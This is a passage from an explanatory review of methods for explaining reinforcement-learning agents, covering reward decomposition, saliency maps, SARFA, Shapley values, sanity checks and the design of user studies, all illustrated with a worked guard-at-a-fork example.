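The agent learns these numbers by shifting its predictions one step. Just after a left turn, it expects −2 at the next step and a discounted 7.2 at the one after. It multiplies both by 0.9, moves them one place later and puts the reward just received, 0, in front. This gives 0, −1.80 and 6.48, the correct start of the list for Left. The agent adds any number pushed out of the last dated place to the "later" total. Towers and colleagues also tried training the network only on the sum of its outputs, but it did not learn the right split,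 which is unsurprising because many different lists have the same sum.

An agent trained in the ordinary way has no such outputs, so Towers and colleagues train a second agent, the student, to replace it. The student learns from a million stored steps of the original agent's play, with a penalty for departing from its policy, and then plays for another four million steps. They tested this on three Atari games. With N = 25, the students scored 399 in Breakout (387 for the original), 1,444 in Space Invaders (1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pacman (2,433). The students' Q-values were also close to the originals'.

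These results show that an agent can learn the extra outputs and still play well. Towers and colleagues do not compare the student's predictions for each step with the rewards that followed, so the results don't show whether rewards arrive when the student predicts them. The explanation also describes the student, so it may not explain why the original agent did something odd, even if the two score similarly.

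The predictions are at least plausible. In one Space Invaders scene, the student predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits a game where the player can only shoot periodically. The predictions had sharp peaks at 6 and 15 steps ahead, but later peaks spread over several steps. In the submarine game Seaquest, the student predicted an earlier reward for firing than for doing nothing, after which the two predictions converged. The total expected reward was similar for both actions, so ordinary Q-values would have shown only that they were close.

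Towers and colleagues interpret the height of a peak as a probability when each reward is either zero or a fixed amount. At the fork, an expected reward of −2 from a penalty of 10 means a 20% chance of capture. This interpretation fails if both gains and losses are possible at the same step. An even chance of gaining or losing 10 has an expected reward of 0, so the chart would show no peak.

### Who names the types, and what do the numbers mean?

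Reward decomposition depends on someone choosing the types of reward. Erwig and colleagues consider this a small burden, since a programmer who writes a reward function must already think about the different ways of earning reward. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to choose the types. The model receives the code of the reward function and a short description of the system, and returns code that splits the reward into named parts. A program can easily check that the parts add up to the original reward, but a person still has to check that the names fit the parts.

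Checking that the parts add up to the expected reward is a weak test of an explanation. Splitting every reward at the fork into two equal halves would give Left two bars of 2.34 and Right two of 2.95, which add up correctly but explain nothing. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) tries to find informative splits automatically by looking for parts that each matter and that an agent can collect without collecting the others. Someone still has to work out what each part stands for. Temporal reward decomposition avoids this problem because its parts correspond to time steps, which don't need interpreting.

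The units are harder to deal with. A guard bar of −1.80 means little to someone who does not know that the agent loses 10 points if captured and earns 10 for reaching the goal. Some reward types exist only to help the agent learn. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, designers add small "shaping" rewards for actions such as approaching the pad slowly. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that these rewards dominated the decisions of agents that landed safely, while the crash penalty had little influence. An engineer would want to know this, but a lay reader might conclude that the agent is indifferent to crashing.

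Bars are easier to understand when they represent quantities that people already use. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2023) explains a video-streaming controller in terms of picture quality, changes in quality and stalling. The controller chose medium quality in one state and high quality in another that looked very similar. The bars showed that it could expect stalling in the first state but not in the second, which a network operator can understand without knowing the reward scale. Splitting expected reward by time does not remove the difficulty with units. When Towers and colleagues later asked people to identify an agent's goal from its expected rewards, participants were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

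Varying the weights is another way to make the units meaningful. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) values players' actions by features such as shot value and time with the ball in the attacking third. It sets the weights by judgement, but anyone can change them afterwards and see how the ranking of actions changes. At the fork, the agent would go left if the penalty for capture were less than about 3.2 points instead of 10. A user learns more from that threshold than from −1.80. The threshold assumes that the agent's later behaviour stays the same, but an agent trained with the new weights might act differently after the fork.

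### Wrong parts and missing events

The parts can be wrong even when the agent acts well, because errors in different parts can cancel out. If the agent's bars for Left were 7.48 for the goal and −2.80 for the guard, the total would still be 4.68 and the agent would still go right, but its explanation would exaggerate the danger from the guard by more than half.

Some of these errors are visible in the bars. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed large positive values for rewards that could only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. They traced the error to the optimiser, which adjusts the network's numbers during training. They doubt anyone would have noticed it from the total alone. However, checking the sign would not reveal the error in a guard bar of −2.80, because that value has the right sign and a believable size.

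Patel and colleagues leave the trained agent unchanged, run it on recorded network conditions, and train a separate predictor to estimate the future rewards of each type. They then compare its predictions with the actual rewards on recordings not used for training. This method suits systems that give informative rewards at every step, but they warn that estimates may vary widely in tasks with rare rewards, such as mazes. Like a simulation, the predictor estimates what the policy leads to, rather than what the agent learned to expect.

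Even accurate bars don't show the events behind them. A one-in-five chance of losing 10 at step 2 and a certain loss of 2 at step 2 both give a guard bar of −1.80, and splitting by time gives −2 in both cases. Towers and colleagues suggest combining their method with reward types and predicting a range of possible rewards for each step, but have tested neither idea. Predicting the full range would distinguish the two cases, though the user still would not know where the guard stood.

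Saliency maps can show which parts of the agent's input influenced each part of the expected reward. Anderson and colleagues drew a map for each reward bar, and Towers and colleagues drew one for the reward expected at each future step. In one Breakout scene, the map for the next step's reward highlighted the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks. This makes sense, since the ball determines what happens next and the remaining bricks determine what is left to win. Near the end of an episode, however, the ball mattered more to the distant reward than to the next one, and Towers and colleagues could not explain why.

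## How do highlighted features represent the same choice?

Reward bars show what the agent expects to receive. A saliency map instead shows a program's scores for how much each part of the agent's input influenced the choice.

Whether such a map marks the guard at the fork depends on how the program computes the scores and which of the agent's outputs it tries to explain. The guard does affect the agent's choice, since removing it raises Q(Left) from 4.68 to 8.10 and leaves Q(Right) at 5.90, so the agent goes left instead of right. But the map may not mark the guard even if the agent has trained on many such forks, some without a guard and some without a goal, so that its Q-values are accurate for all of them.

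### Gradients and relevance propagation

The gradient method asks how fast an output S would change if one part of the input, xᵢ, changed very slightly:

score of xᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Let g be the guard's visibility in the input, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible). One network might have learned Q(Left) = 8.10 − 3.42g, so the gradient of Q(Left) with respect to g is −3.42. In another, Q(Left) might fall by the full 3.42 by g = 0.5 and stay constant after that. The second network's Q-values match the first's at both g = 0 and g = 1, but its gradient at g = 1 is zero because making a fully visible guard slightly fainter doesn't change Q(Left). A gradient map of the second network would leave the guard dark, even though deleting the guard would reverse the agent's choice.

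Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x̄, in which the feature is absent, to the actual input x:

score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

When the baseline is a fork without the guard, the guard's score for Q(Left) is 4.68 − 8.10 = −3.42 in both networks.

Relevance propagation also works backwards from the output, but it uses the intermediate results of the network's calculation to assign each neuron a relevance. In a simple version, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron with a relevance of 6 received 2 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get relevances of 4 and 2. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that, in networks that have no added constants and use ReLU units, which replace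 negative values with zero, a common version gives the same scores as multiplying each input by its gradient, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ.

### Blurring part of the picture

Gradients are quick to compute, but they measure the effects of small changes that may have no physical meaning, such as one pixel of the guard's hat becoming slightly darker. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) make a larger and more meaningful change by blurring a small region of the screen, then measure how much the agent's output changes. This perturbation method needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, not access to the inside of the network.

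They make the altered image I′ by mixing the original image I with a blurred copy A, pixel by pixel:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

The mask M is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades towards 0 around it. The blur mostly removes information about where things are. If it covers the ball in Pong, for example, the agent becomes less certain of the ball's position. A grey square would hide the region more completely than the blur, but it would add new edges and a new colour.

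Their agents have a policy and a separate estimate of the state's value, V, so Greydanus and colleagues draw two maps. The score for the policy is

½ × Σ (uₐ(I) − uₐ(I′))²

where uₐ is the raw score that the network gives action a before it converts the scores into probabilities. The score for the value is ½ × (V(I) − V(I′))². The program repeats this at every fifth pixel and fills in the gaps.

In Pong, the agent often won with a shot that its opponent could not return. In the maps, the policy responded to little besides the agent's own paddle as the ball approached, and not even to the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the game is deterministic. From the video alone, they had thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

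That is a plausible reading, but nobody knew the right answer in advance. Another of their experiments is more convincing because the researchers did know it. They trained agents to copy an expert agent, and added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that encoded the move the expert would make. Control agents received random hints. All the agents played well, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them. The maps showed a clear difference in all three games, because the agents with useful hints responded to the hint pixels. A small survey also suggested that the maps helped students recognise which agent had the sounder strategy.

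### Opposite maps of one decision

A perturbation method has to reduce the changes in the agent's outputs to one score, and there are several ways to do so. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, criticise two of them. One is the sum over all actions that Greydanus and colleagues use. The other, from Iyer and colleagues, is the change in the Q-value of the chosen action â when the state s becomes the altered state s′:

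Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â)

At the fork, â is Right, and removing the guard leaves Q(Right) at 5.90. The guard's score is therefore zero and the map is dark there, even though the guard determined the choice. The goal is bright because removing it would lower Q(Right) from 5.90 to 0.

Squaring the changes in both Q-values does give the guard a score, ½ × 3.42² = 5.85. But removing the goal lowers both values by about 6, so the goal scores 38.4 and dominates the map, even though the reward bars showed that the agent would go right without it. Any feature that added 2.42 to both Q-values would also score about as much as the guard without changing which action had the higher value.

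Puri and colleagues show the same problem in chess. Stockfish, a strong chess program, moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but both of the older methods highlight it, since White's position would be much worse without it. Their alternative is SARFA, short for "specific and relevant feature attribution". It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using a softmax:

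P(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

The first part of the score, Δp, is the fall in the chosen action's share when the feature is removed:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If removing a feature changes every Q-value by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero. The second part looks only at the other actions. SARFA computes their shares among themselves, before and after the removal, and measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. It then combines the parts:

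K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low if either of them is low.

At the fork, Right's share is 0.773 with the guard and 0.100 without it, so Δp is 0.673. Left is the only other action and always has all of the remaining share, so D is 0 and K is 1. The guard's score is 2 × 0.673 / 1.673, or about 0.80. Removing the goal raises Right's share to 0.858, so the goal's score is slightly negative, and a map that shows only positive influence would not highlight it.

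| What the map explains | Guard | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Q(Right), the chosen action | 0 | 5.90 |
| Q(Left), the foil | −3.42 | 6.48 |
| Q(Right) minus Q(Left) | 3.42 | −0.58 |
| All Q-values, squared changes | 5.85 | 38.4 |
| SARFA | 0.80 | −0.19 |

The rows have different units, so values can only be meaningfully compared within a row. The first row would produce a map with a bright goal and a dark guard, and the last row would produce the reverse. Both maps are accurate, but the first shows what makes going right valuable, while the last shows what makes the agent prefer it to going left. A viewer who doesn't know which output a map explains can easily confuse the two.

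SARFA's score depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designer divided every reward by ten, the agent would behave exactly the same, but the gaps between the values entering the softmax would shrink, and the guard's score would fall from 0.80 to 0.16.

The second part of the score has a deeper problem. Puri and colleagues want to ignore features that affect only the other actions, such as a black pawn in the chess example whose removal improves a different bishop move. The guard also affects only the other action, but it isn't penalized because there is just one alternative. Suppose we add a third, safe path that reaches the goal at step 8 and is worth 4.78. The agent still goes right, and it would still go left without the guard. But removing the guard now changes the balance between the two alternatives, so K drops to 0.63, Δp to 0.52, and the guard's score to 0.57. A feature that makes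 left worse is highly relevant to someone who asks "why right rather than left?", but SARFA's penalty can lower its score.

Puri and colleagues compared the maps with the pieces that three expert players marked as important in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA's maps matched the experts' choices most closely. This shows that the maps look sensible to people who understand chess, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a program may find a move for reasons that an expert would not give.

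### What the bright spot leaves out

Even when the guard is the brightest feature on the map, the viewer has to guess why it affected the choice. Suppose the guard were replaced with a toll gate that always deducts 3.80 points at step 2. The toll is worth −3.42 at the fork, so Q(Left) is again 4.68, and removing the gate again raises it to 8.10. The gate would get the same scores as the guard in every row, so the scores can't distinguish an agent avoiding a one-in-five chance of capture from one avoiding a certain toll.

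The scores also measure something different from the reward bars. The guard bar for Left was −1.80, the expected penalty for capture, while removing the guard raises Q(Left) by 3.42. The other 1.62 comes from the goal, which a captured agent never reaches. Someone who sees both explanations might think they disagree about the guard, but the bar describes a type of reward and the score describes an object on the screen. The discount factor also helped decide the choice, but it can't appear on any map because it is not part of the input.

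Greydanus and colleagues encountered this limit with a weak Ms. Pacman agent. The maps showed that it was not tracking the ghosts, which helped explain why it kept running into them. To find out why it had not learned to track them, the researchers had to look at the reward function, which gave zero reward rather than a penalty for being caught.

### Averaging over every combination

Removing features one at a time fails to show their influence when either of two features is enough to produce the same choice. If two guards stand on the left-hand path and either one is enough to make the agent go right, removing one leaves the choice unchanged. Each guard therefore appears to have no influence, although removing both would send the agent left.

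Shapley values solve this by considering every combination. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Let v(C) be the output when the agent has only the set of features C, and let n be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum covers every set C that does not contain i, and |C| is the number of features in it. The second bracket is what the feature adds to the set. The first is a weight, chosen so that the result equals the average contribution over all the orders in which the features could arrive. With two guards there are two orders. Whichever guard arrives first changes the action from Left to Right, and the second changes nothing, so each guard gets a score of ½.

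Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a 100-seat parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can form a majority, so all three have a Shapley value of ⅓. Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only way to divide credit that meets a few conditions, including that the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable members get the same share, and a member who never makes a difference gets nothing.

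The proof is a good reason to prefer Shapley values once v is fixed, but the user still has to choose v by deciding which output to explain and what it means for a feature to be missing. Calculating exact values can also take too much computation, since n features have 2ⁿ combinations. Beechey and colleagues computed exact values for a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares, which has 65,536 combinations and about 175,000 states, and describe this as the feasible limit. The Atari frames that Greydanus and colleagues used each have 6,400 pixels. Programs can estimate Shapley values from random samples of the combinations, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this problem.

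### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues' framework, SVERL, uses Shapley values to connect features with consequences. It separately explains the agent's behaviour (the probability that it takes an action), the outcome (the return it actually gets on average), and the prediction (an estimate of that return, made by the agent or an observer). When a feature is missing, SVERL averages over the states the agent visits that match the remaining features.

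Suppose half the forks that the agent meets have a guard, and half don't. To keep to a single feature, assume that the agent always knows it is at a fork and only the guard can be hidden. If it can't tell whether there is a guard, SVERL assumes that it behaves as it does on average, going right half the time. At a fork that does have a guard, the results are:

| Quantity | Guard known | Guard unknown | Guard's contribution |
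|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of going right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Outcome: average return | 5.90 | 5.29 | 0.61 |
| Prediction: estimated return | 5.90 | 7.00 | −1.10 |

For the outcome, the uninformed agent gets 5.90 half the time and 4.68 the other half. For the prediction, an observer who can't see whether there is a guard would estimate the average of 5.90 and 8.10. So the same feature helps the agent, which can avoid a guard it sees, but lowers the estimate of how well the agent will do, because it does worse when there is a guard.

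These quantities are often confused. Beechey and colleagues point out that several earlier studies computed Shapley values for an agent's value estimate, which can explain a prediction but not the agent's behaviour. Their example is a noughts-and-crosses agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent. Every game is a draw, so the estimated return is always zero and no square contributes to the prediction. A map of the value estimate would therefore be blank even when the agent must block or lose, although the opponent's two marks have the highest scores for the outcome in that position.

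A feature can also affect behaviour without affecting the outcome. In another of their examples, a self-driving car follows a road sign and turns right, but the road to the left is equally short, so the sign influences the car's action without increasing its return.

SVERL brings the two kinds of explanation closer together, though it still expresses the outcome as a single number. An outcome score of 0.61 means that seeing the guard is worth 0.61 points, but it doesn't mention capture. Beechey and colleagues note that the framework could explain other outcomes, such as the next state, and leave this to future work. At the fork, it could explain the probability of capture, which is 0 if the agent sees the guard and 0.1 if it doesn't. The explanation would then name both the feature and the event: seeing the guard lowers the risk of capture by ten percentage points.

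The scores are hard to combine into a picture of the whole policy. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's contribution to behaviour always averages zero over the states the agent visits. At forks with a guard, the guard feature contributes +0.5 to going right, and at forks without one it contributes −0.5. They warn that Shapley values do not reveal the agent's internal reasoning and are easy to misread. In an earlier paper, they themselves swapped the contributions of two coordinates in a simulated taxi task and still wrote a plausible interpretation of the result. They have not yet tested whether SVERL helps users.

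### Testing the stories people tell about maps

People who interpret saliency maps usually claim more than that a region influenced the output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent saw a diver in the game but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

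Atrey and colleagues tested three such claims with Toybox, which provides versions of several Atari games in which researchers can change the state of the game itself. The game then draws a normal screen from the changed state, so the agent sees a situation that could occur in play. They checked gradient maps, the blur-based maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and maps made by masking whole objects.

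The first claim concerned Breakout, in which players bounce a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall. The tunnel can be bright on the map, so people have concluded that these agents learn to aim at tunnels. If they do, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways or reflected the whole scene, the bright area did not reliably move with the tunnel.

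The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the map often highlighted the on-screen score as brightly as the player. This could suggest that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward in every case, often because it died early, so the score did matter. Yet the brightness of the score over time stayed close to the original pattern, and changes in brightness were only weakly correlated with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The map showed that the score influenced the agent, but not how it did so or how much harm a wrong score would do.

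The third claim, that enemies in Amidar were brighter when they were close to the player, was not supported. Atrey and colleagues thought they saw this pattern, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer or further away barely changed their brightness.

These results cast more doubt on the interpretations than on the maps. A Breakout agent may respond to a tunnel on only one side of the screen, so the map could be right even though "it aims at tunnels" is wrong. The tests also used only one agent per game, so they can't establish how often such claims fail. They support Atrey and colleagues' advice to use a map to form a hypothesis and then test it. At the fork, someone who sees the guard highlighted on a map might claim that the agent recognises guards. They could test this by replacing the guard with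 a harmless statue of the same size and colour. If the agent still goes right, it may be responding to any dark shape beside the path.

### Does the map depend on what the agent learned?

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more basic test. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the learned numbers in image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

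Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Its maps looked much like those of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in an image without a trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the scores, but the outline of a bird in the original photo was still visible after several more layers were random, so a viewer could mistake the map for a sensible explanation.

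Failing the test is not always conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images used, and that guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects but only one determined the label. Passing doesn't prove faithfulness either, since a map can change with the network and still highlight the wrong things.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied the first test to agents. It compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 states from each of four Atari games. Most of the maps depended on what the agent had learned. Only the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, which most directly affects the choice of action. Replacing that method's blur with black circles made no real difference,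 but scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions largely fixed the problem.

This fix is not enough, as the fork example shows. A map of the chosen action's Q-value can depend strongly on the output layer and still not highlight the guard, because Q(Right) doesn't change when the guard disappears.

Huber and colleagues also tested faithfulness more directly by hiding the whole screen and uncovering it a little at a time, starting with the pixels that the map scored highest. If the map is faithful, the agent's output should recover quickly. They measured this separately for the Q-value and for the advantage, which is how much the chosen action's value exceeds the value of the state. When they hid pixels by turning them black, SARFA was best for the advantage in three of the four games, while other methods did better for the Q-value. All the other methods regularly highlighted the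 on-screen score, but none of the SARFA maps they looked at did. Like the goal at the fork, the score indicates how well the game is going, but it may have little bearing on which move to make next.

### Inputs the agent has never seen

The same tests showed that a map from any perturbation method measures how sensitive the agent is to one particular kind of damage to its input. When Huber and colleagues hid the screen with random pixels instead of black ones, SARFA did worse than random maps on the advantage in Ms. Pacman. It recovered when they also used noise to produce its maps, but those maps did badly on the black screens. Blurring did not avoid this dependence on the type of damage, although researchers had introduced it partly for that purpose.

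Atrey and colleagues explain that a game never produces a screen with a blurred patch or a black square, so the network was never trained on such images and its output for them may mean little. If someone hides the guard at the fork behind a black square, the agent might treat the square as a pit. Q(Left) would then stay low, and the map would show that the guard had no influence.

Atrey and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the state of the game, so that the game drew a proper screen. But this requires a simulator that lets researchers move or remove objects, and someone has to decide which objects to change. Another option is to train a network to draw realistic alternatives. Atrey and colleagues mention that Olson and colleagues used a generative network to produce altered game states in which the agent would act differently.

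SVERL avoids impossible inputs differently, by replacing missing features only with values from states the agent visits. But this can give credit to features the network ignores. Suppose every guard at a fork stands beside a lamp, and the agent's network ignores lamps. The lamp is then as informative as the guard, so SVERL splits the 0.5 between them and gives the lamp 0.25. Drawing the missing features independently would correctly give the lamp nothing, but only by running the network on lamps without guards and guards without lamps, inputs it was never given. Beechey and colleagues prefer SVERL's approach and say that users need to know which approach produced their scores. To use SVERL's approach on a large problem, a program would also have to learn which states go with which features. They suggest learning this from the agent's stored experience, but have not yet tried it.

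## How do studies test whether an explanation helps?

Hiding a screen and uncovering the brightest pixels first can show whether a saliency map is faithful to the agent, but not whether a person can learn anything from it. To test that, researchers give people an explanation and a task. The choice of task matters because people want explanations for different reasons, and an explanation that answers one question may not help with another. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists ten questions that might lead someone to ask for an explanation, including "How does it work?", "What will it do next?" and "How do I avoid the failure modes?"

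### What participants have to do

In the most open-ended task, participants describe the agent in their own words. Anderson and colleagues explained each decision an agent made in a small strategy game, then asked participants how the agent worked in general. These descriptions can reveal misconceptions that researchers didn't think to ask about. But researchers have to read and score every answer, and a participant who writes well may score higher than one who understands the agent better.

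Predictions of the agent's next action are quicker to score, since researchers can run the policy to get the right answer. Their difficulty depends on the number of options. Anderson and colleagues let participants choose from every action available to the agent, whereas an earlier StarCraft 2 study that they compare with their own offered only some. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, assess several such tasks and point out that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so predicting one of them may have little practical value. A participant could also know which goal the agent at the fork is heading for without knowing which way it will turn.

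Goal identification tests this longer view. Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward function: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, or for losing a life quickly. Participants saw an explanation of one agent's decision and chose its goal from the four. Their answers are marked against the agent's reward function, which reflects what the agent learned to do only if training worked. An agent rewarded for eating dots may have learned little more than to avoid ghosts, and a participant who correctly noticed this would be marked wrong. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking participants what the agent is trying to do over its next few steps. They know of no objective way to determine such a sub-goal, so researchers would probably have to label each state by hand.

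Another task is to choose the better of two agents, as in the small survey by Greydanus and colleagues. Developers make the same choice when they decide which version to release. However, a participant may choose correctly from a single visible difference, without being able to predict how either agent would act in other situations.

In a diagnosis task, participants look for the cause of a failure. *ACTER* (2024) used only failures that exactly one alternative sequence of actions would have prevented. This gives each question a definite answer, but real failures could often have been prevented in several ways.

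In some studies, people do the task themselves with the agent's help. Puri and colleagues, for example, measured how well people solved chess puzzles when they could see a program's saliency maps. When a person and an agent share a task, researchers can also count how often they interfere with each other, which Gyevnar and Towers consider realistic but hard to measure. The final score is easier to record, but a skilled player may score well without reading the explanation, and a novice may do so by copying the agent.

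### One pair of explanations, two opposite results

Suppose researchers train two agents at a fork with coins scattered along both paths. The first agent is rewarded for reaching the goal, and the second for each coin it collects. Both lose points if the guard on the left catches them, so both go right, but either would go left if the guard were gone. For each agent, the researchers prepare a short video of what it did after an earlier right turn and a saliency map of its preference for Right over Left.

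If the question is "What is this agent's goal?", a participant can answer easily from the video. The first agent walks straight past the coins to the goal, and the second zigzags down the corridor picking them up. The saliency maps help little, because the guard is the brightest spot on both. If the question is "What was the agent looking at when it turned right?", the map nearly gives the answer, while the video shows a corridor with no guard in it. Researchers would report that videos work better than saliency maps if they asked only the first question, and the opposite if they asked only the second, even with the same agents and explanations.

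Either question can be a fair test for someone who needs that answer. A person who wants to know an agent's goal should prefer the explanation that makes it obvious. But answering one question correctly is poor evidence that someone understands the agent better overall. To test that, the researchers could ask something that neither explanation shows, such as what the first agent would do if the guard moved to the right-hand path. It would go left, since the short path would now be safe. Participants would have to work this out from what they had learned about the agent's destination or its response to the guard.

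Some tasks cannot test certain explanations because the explanations give away the answer. Gyevnar and Towers note that a test that asks people to predict the agent's next action cannot include explanations that name the action, and a test that asks them to identify its goal cannot include explanations that describe the goal. Counterfactual explanations have a similar problem if the task is to find a change that would alter the agent's action, because they normally show such a change.

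### Choices that decide what a comparison can show

People can often guess what an agent will do by watching it or imagining what they would do in its place. So if a study has no group that receives no explanation, researchers can rank the explanations but can't tell whether any of them helped, or whether the worst did harm. Anderson and colleagues divided 124 people into four groups, who saw saliency maps, reward bars, both, or neither. This design can also show whether the two explanations work better together than alone. Gyevnar and Towers recommend a no-explanation condition in every study, and suggest that it could consist of a plain statement of the agent's next action. If people do just as well with only that statement, they don't need the rest of the explanation.

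Chance level is a weaker standard. With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time on average. Towers and colleagues collected 400 answers for each explanation. If those answers were independent, pure guessing would score between about 21% and 29% in 95% of such studies, so a score of 28% would be no evidence that an explanation helped. One person's score is far less informative, since 26% of people who guess on four questions will get at least two right. People can also score higher without understanding the agent than the number of options suggests. If an agent goes right in 90% of the test states, someone who always answers "right" will score 90%.

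Researchers also have to decide how many explanations each person sees. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) uses a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one. This prevents one explanation from affecting how people read the next, but the groups may differ by chance, so the design needs more participants. Towers and colleagues used a within-subjects design, in which every participant saw all four explanations. This allows researchers to compare the same person's results across explanations, but people may use what they learned from one explanation when they read another. For instance, someone who has just watched videos of the Ms. Pacman agents already has a better idea of how each agent behaves before seeing the saliency maps. Towers and colleagues randomised the order,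 which spreads this effect across the explanations but doesn't remove it.

The timing of the explanation changes what the test measures. Narayanan and colleagues left the decision tree on the screen while people made their predictions, so they tested whether people could use it as a reference. *RACCER* (2023) had a training phase with ten example states, followed by a test phase. Separating the two can show whether people learned something they can apply to new states. Timing is especially important for reward bars, because they can reveal the next action. At the fork, the bars add up to 4.68 for Left and 5.90 for Right, so anyone who sees them before answering can predict the turn by adding them up. Researchers can avoid this by showing the bars only after the answer and then asking about another state.

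Tambwekar and Gombolay asked participants the same four questions before and after showing them an explanation. This measures each person's improvement, but some of that improvement may come from having a second try. Every group had one, so the comparison between explanations is more reliable than any estimate of how much an explanation helped.

The hardest problem is that two explanations usually differ in more than one way. Towers and colleagues compared a video, a saliency map, a sentence, and a chart with text. If the video does best, it may be because it shows consequences, because it contains many more images than a single map, or because people find videos easy to follow. Tambwekar and Gombolay avoided this problem by presenting one policy in four formats: a decision tree, a program, a paragraph of text, and a simplified version of that text. All four contained the whole policy, so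 any difference in performance had to come from the presentation.

Consequence-based and feature-based explanations can't contain the same information, because their content is what researchers want to compare, but they can use the same medium and be roughly the same length. At the fork, for example, each fits in one sentence. Researchers could also show two groups the same video of the expected future and add highlights for only one group, to test whether the highlights help.

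### What people can do and what they think they understand

Many studies ask participants to rate an explanation instead of, or as well as, using it. Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. They distinguish it from an explanation's "goodness", which independent judges assess using a checklist of properties such as clarity and precision. They hypothesize that good, satisfying explanations lead to a better mental model, which in turn leads to better performance and appropriate trust. If any of these steps fails, people may like an explanation that doesn't help them.

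To check their satisfaction scale, Hoffman and colleagues had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but only marginally significant with so few people. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The scale might not detect an explanation that was well written but false, since a reader who doesn't know the right answer has little reason to feel dissatisfied.

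Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should measure whether an explanation changes what people can do, because ratings record users' opinions and may depend on how researchers word the questions and whom they recruit. They would still collect ratings, partly to compare them with performance and partly because they may indicate whether people would adopt an explanation. An explanation that leaves someone confident but wrong may be worse than no explanation, and in the goal-identification study, self-ratings did not track accuracy. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used both measures, counting correct answers and separately collecting ratings of satisfaction and trust.

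Gyevnar and Towers call measures of people's behaviour "objective". *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead uses the term only for measures that need no human feedback, such as the agent's rewards, and calls any measure based on human feedback "subjective". A prediction test with human participants could therefore be objective by the first definition and subjective by the second.

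Tambwekar and Gombolay found that people can rate an explanation as more useful even when it helps them less. In their experiment, 231 people recruited online predicted the movements of a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. After adjusting for earlier answers, people who saw the decision tree answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than those who saw the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than those who saw the original text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree. The text formats also did relatively worse among people with more computer science experience, so the best format may depend on the reader.

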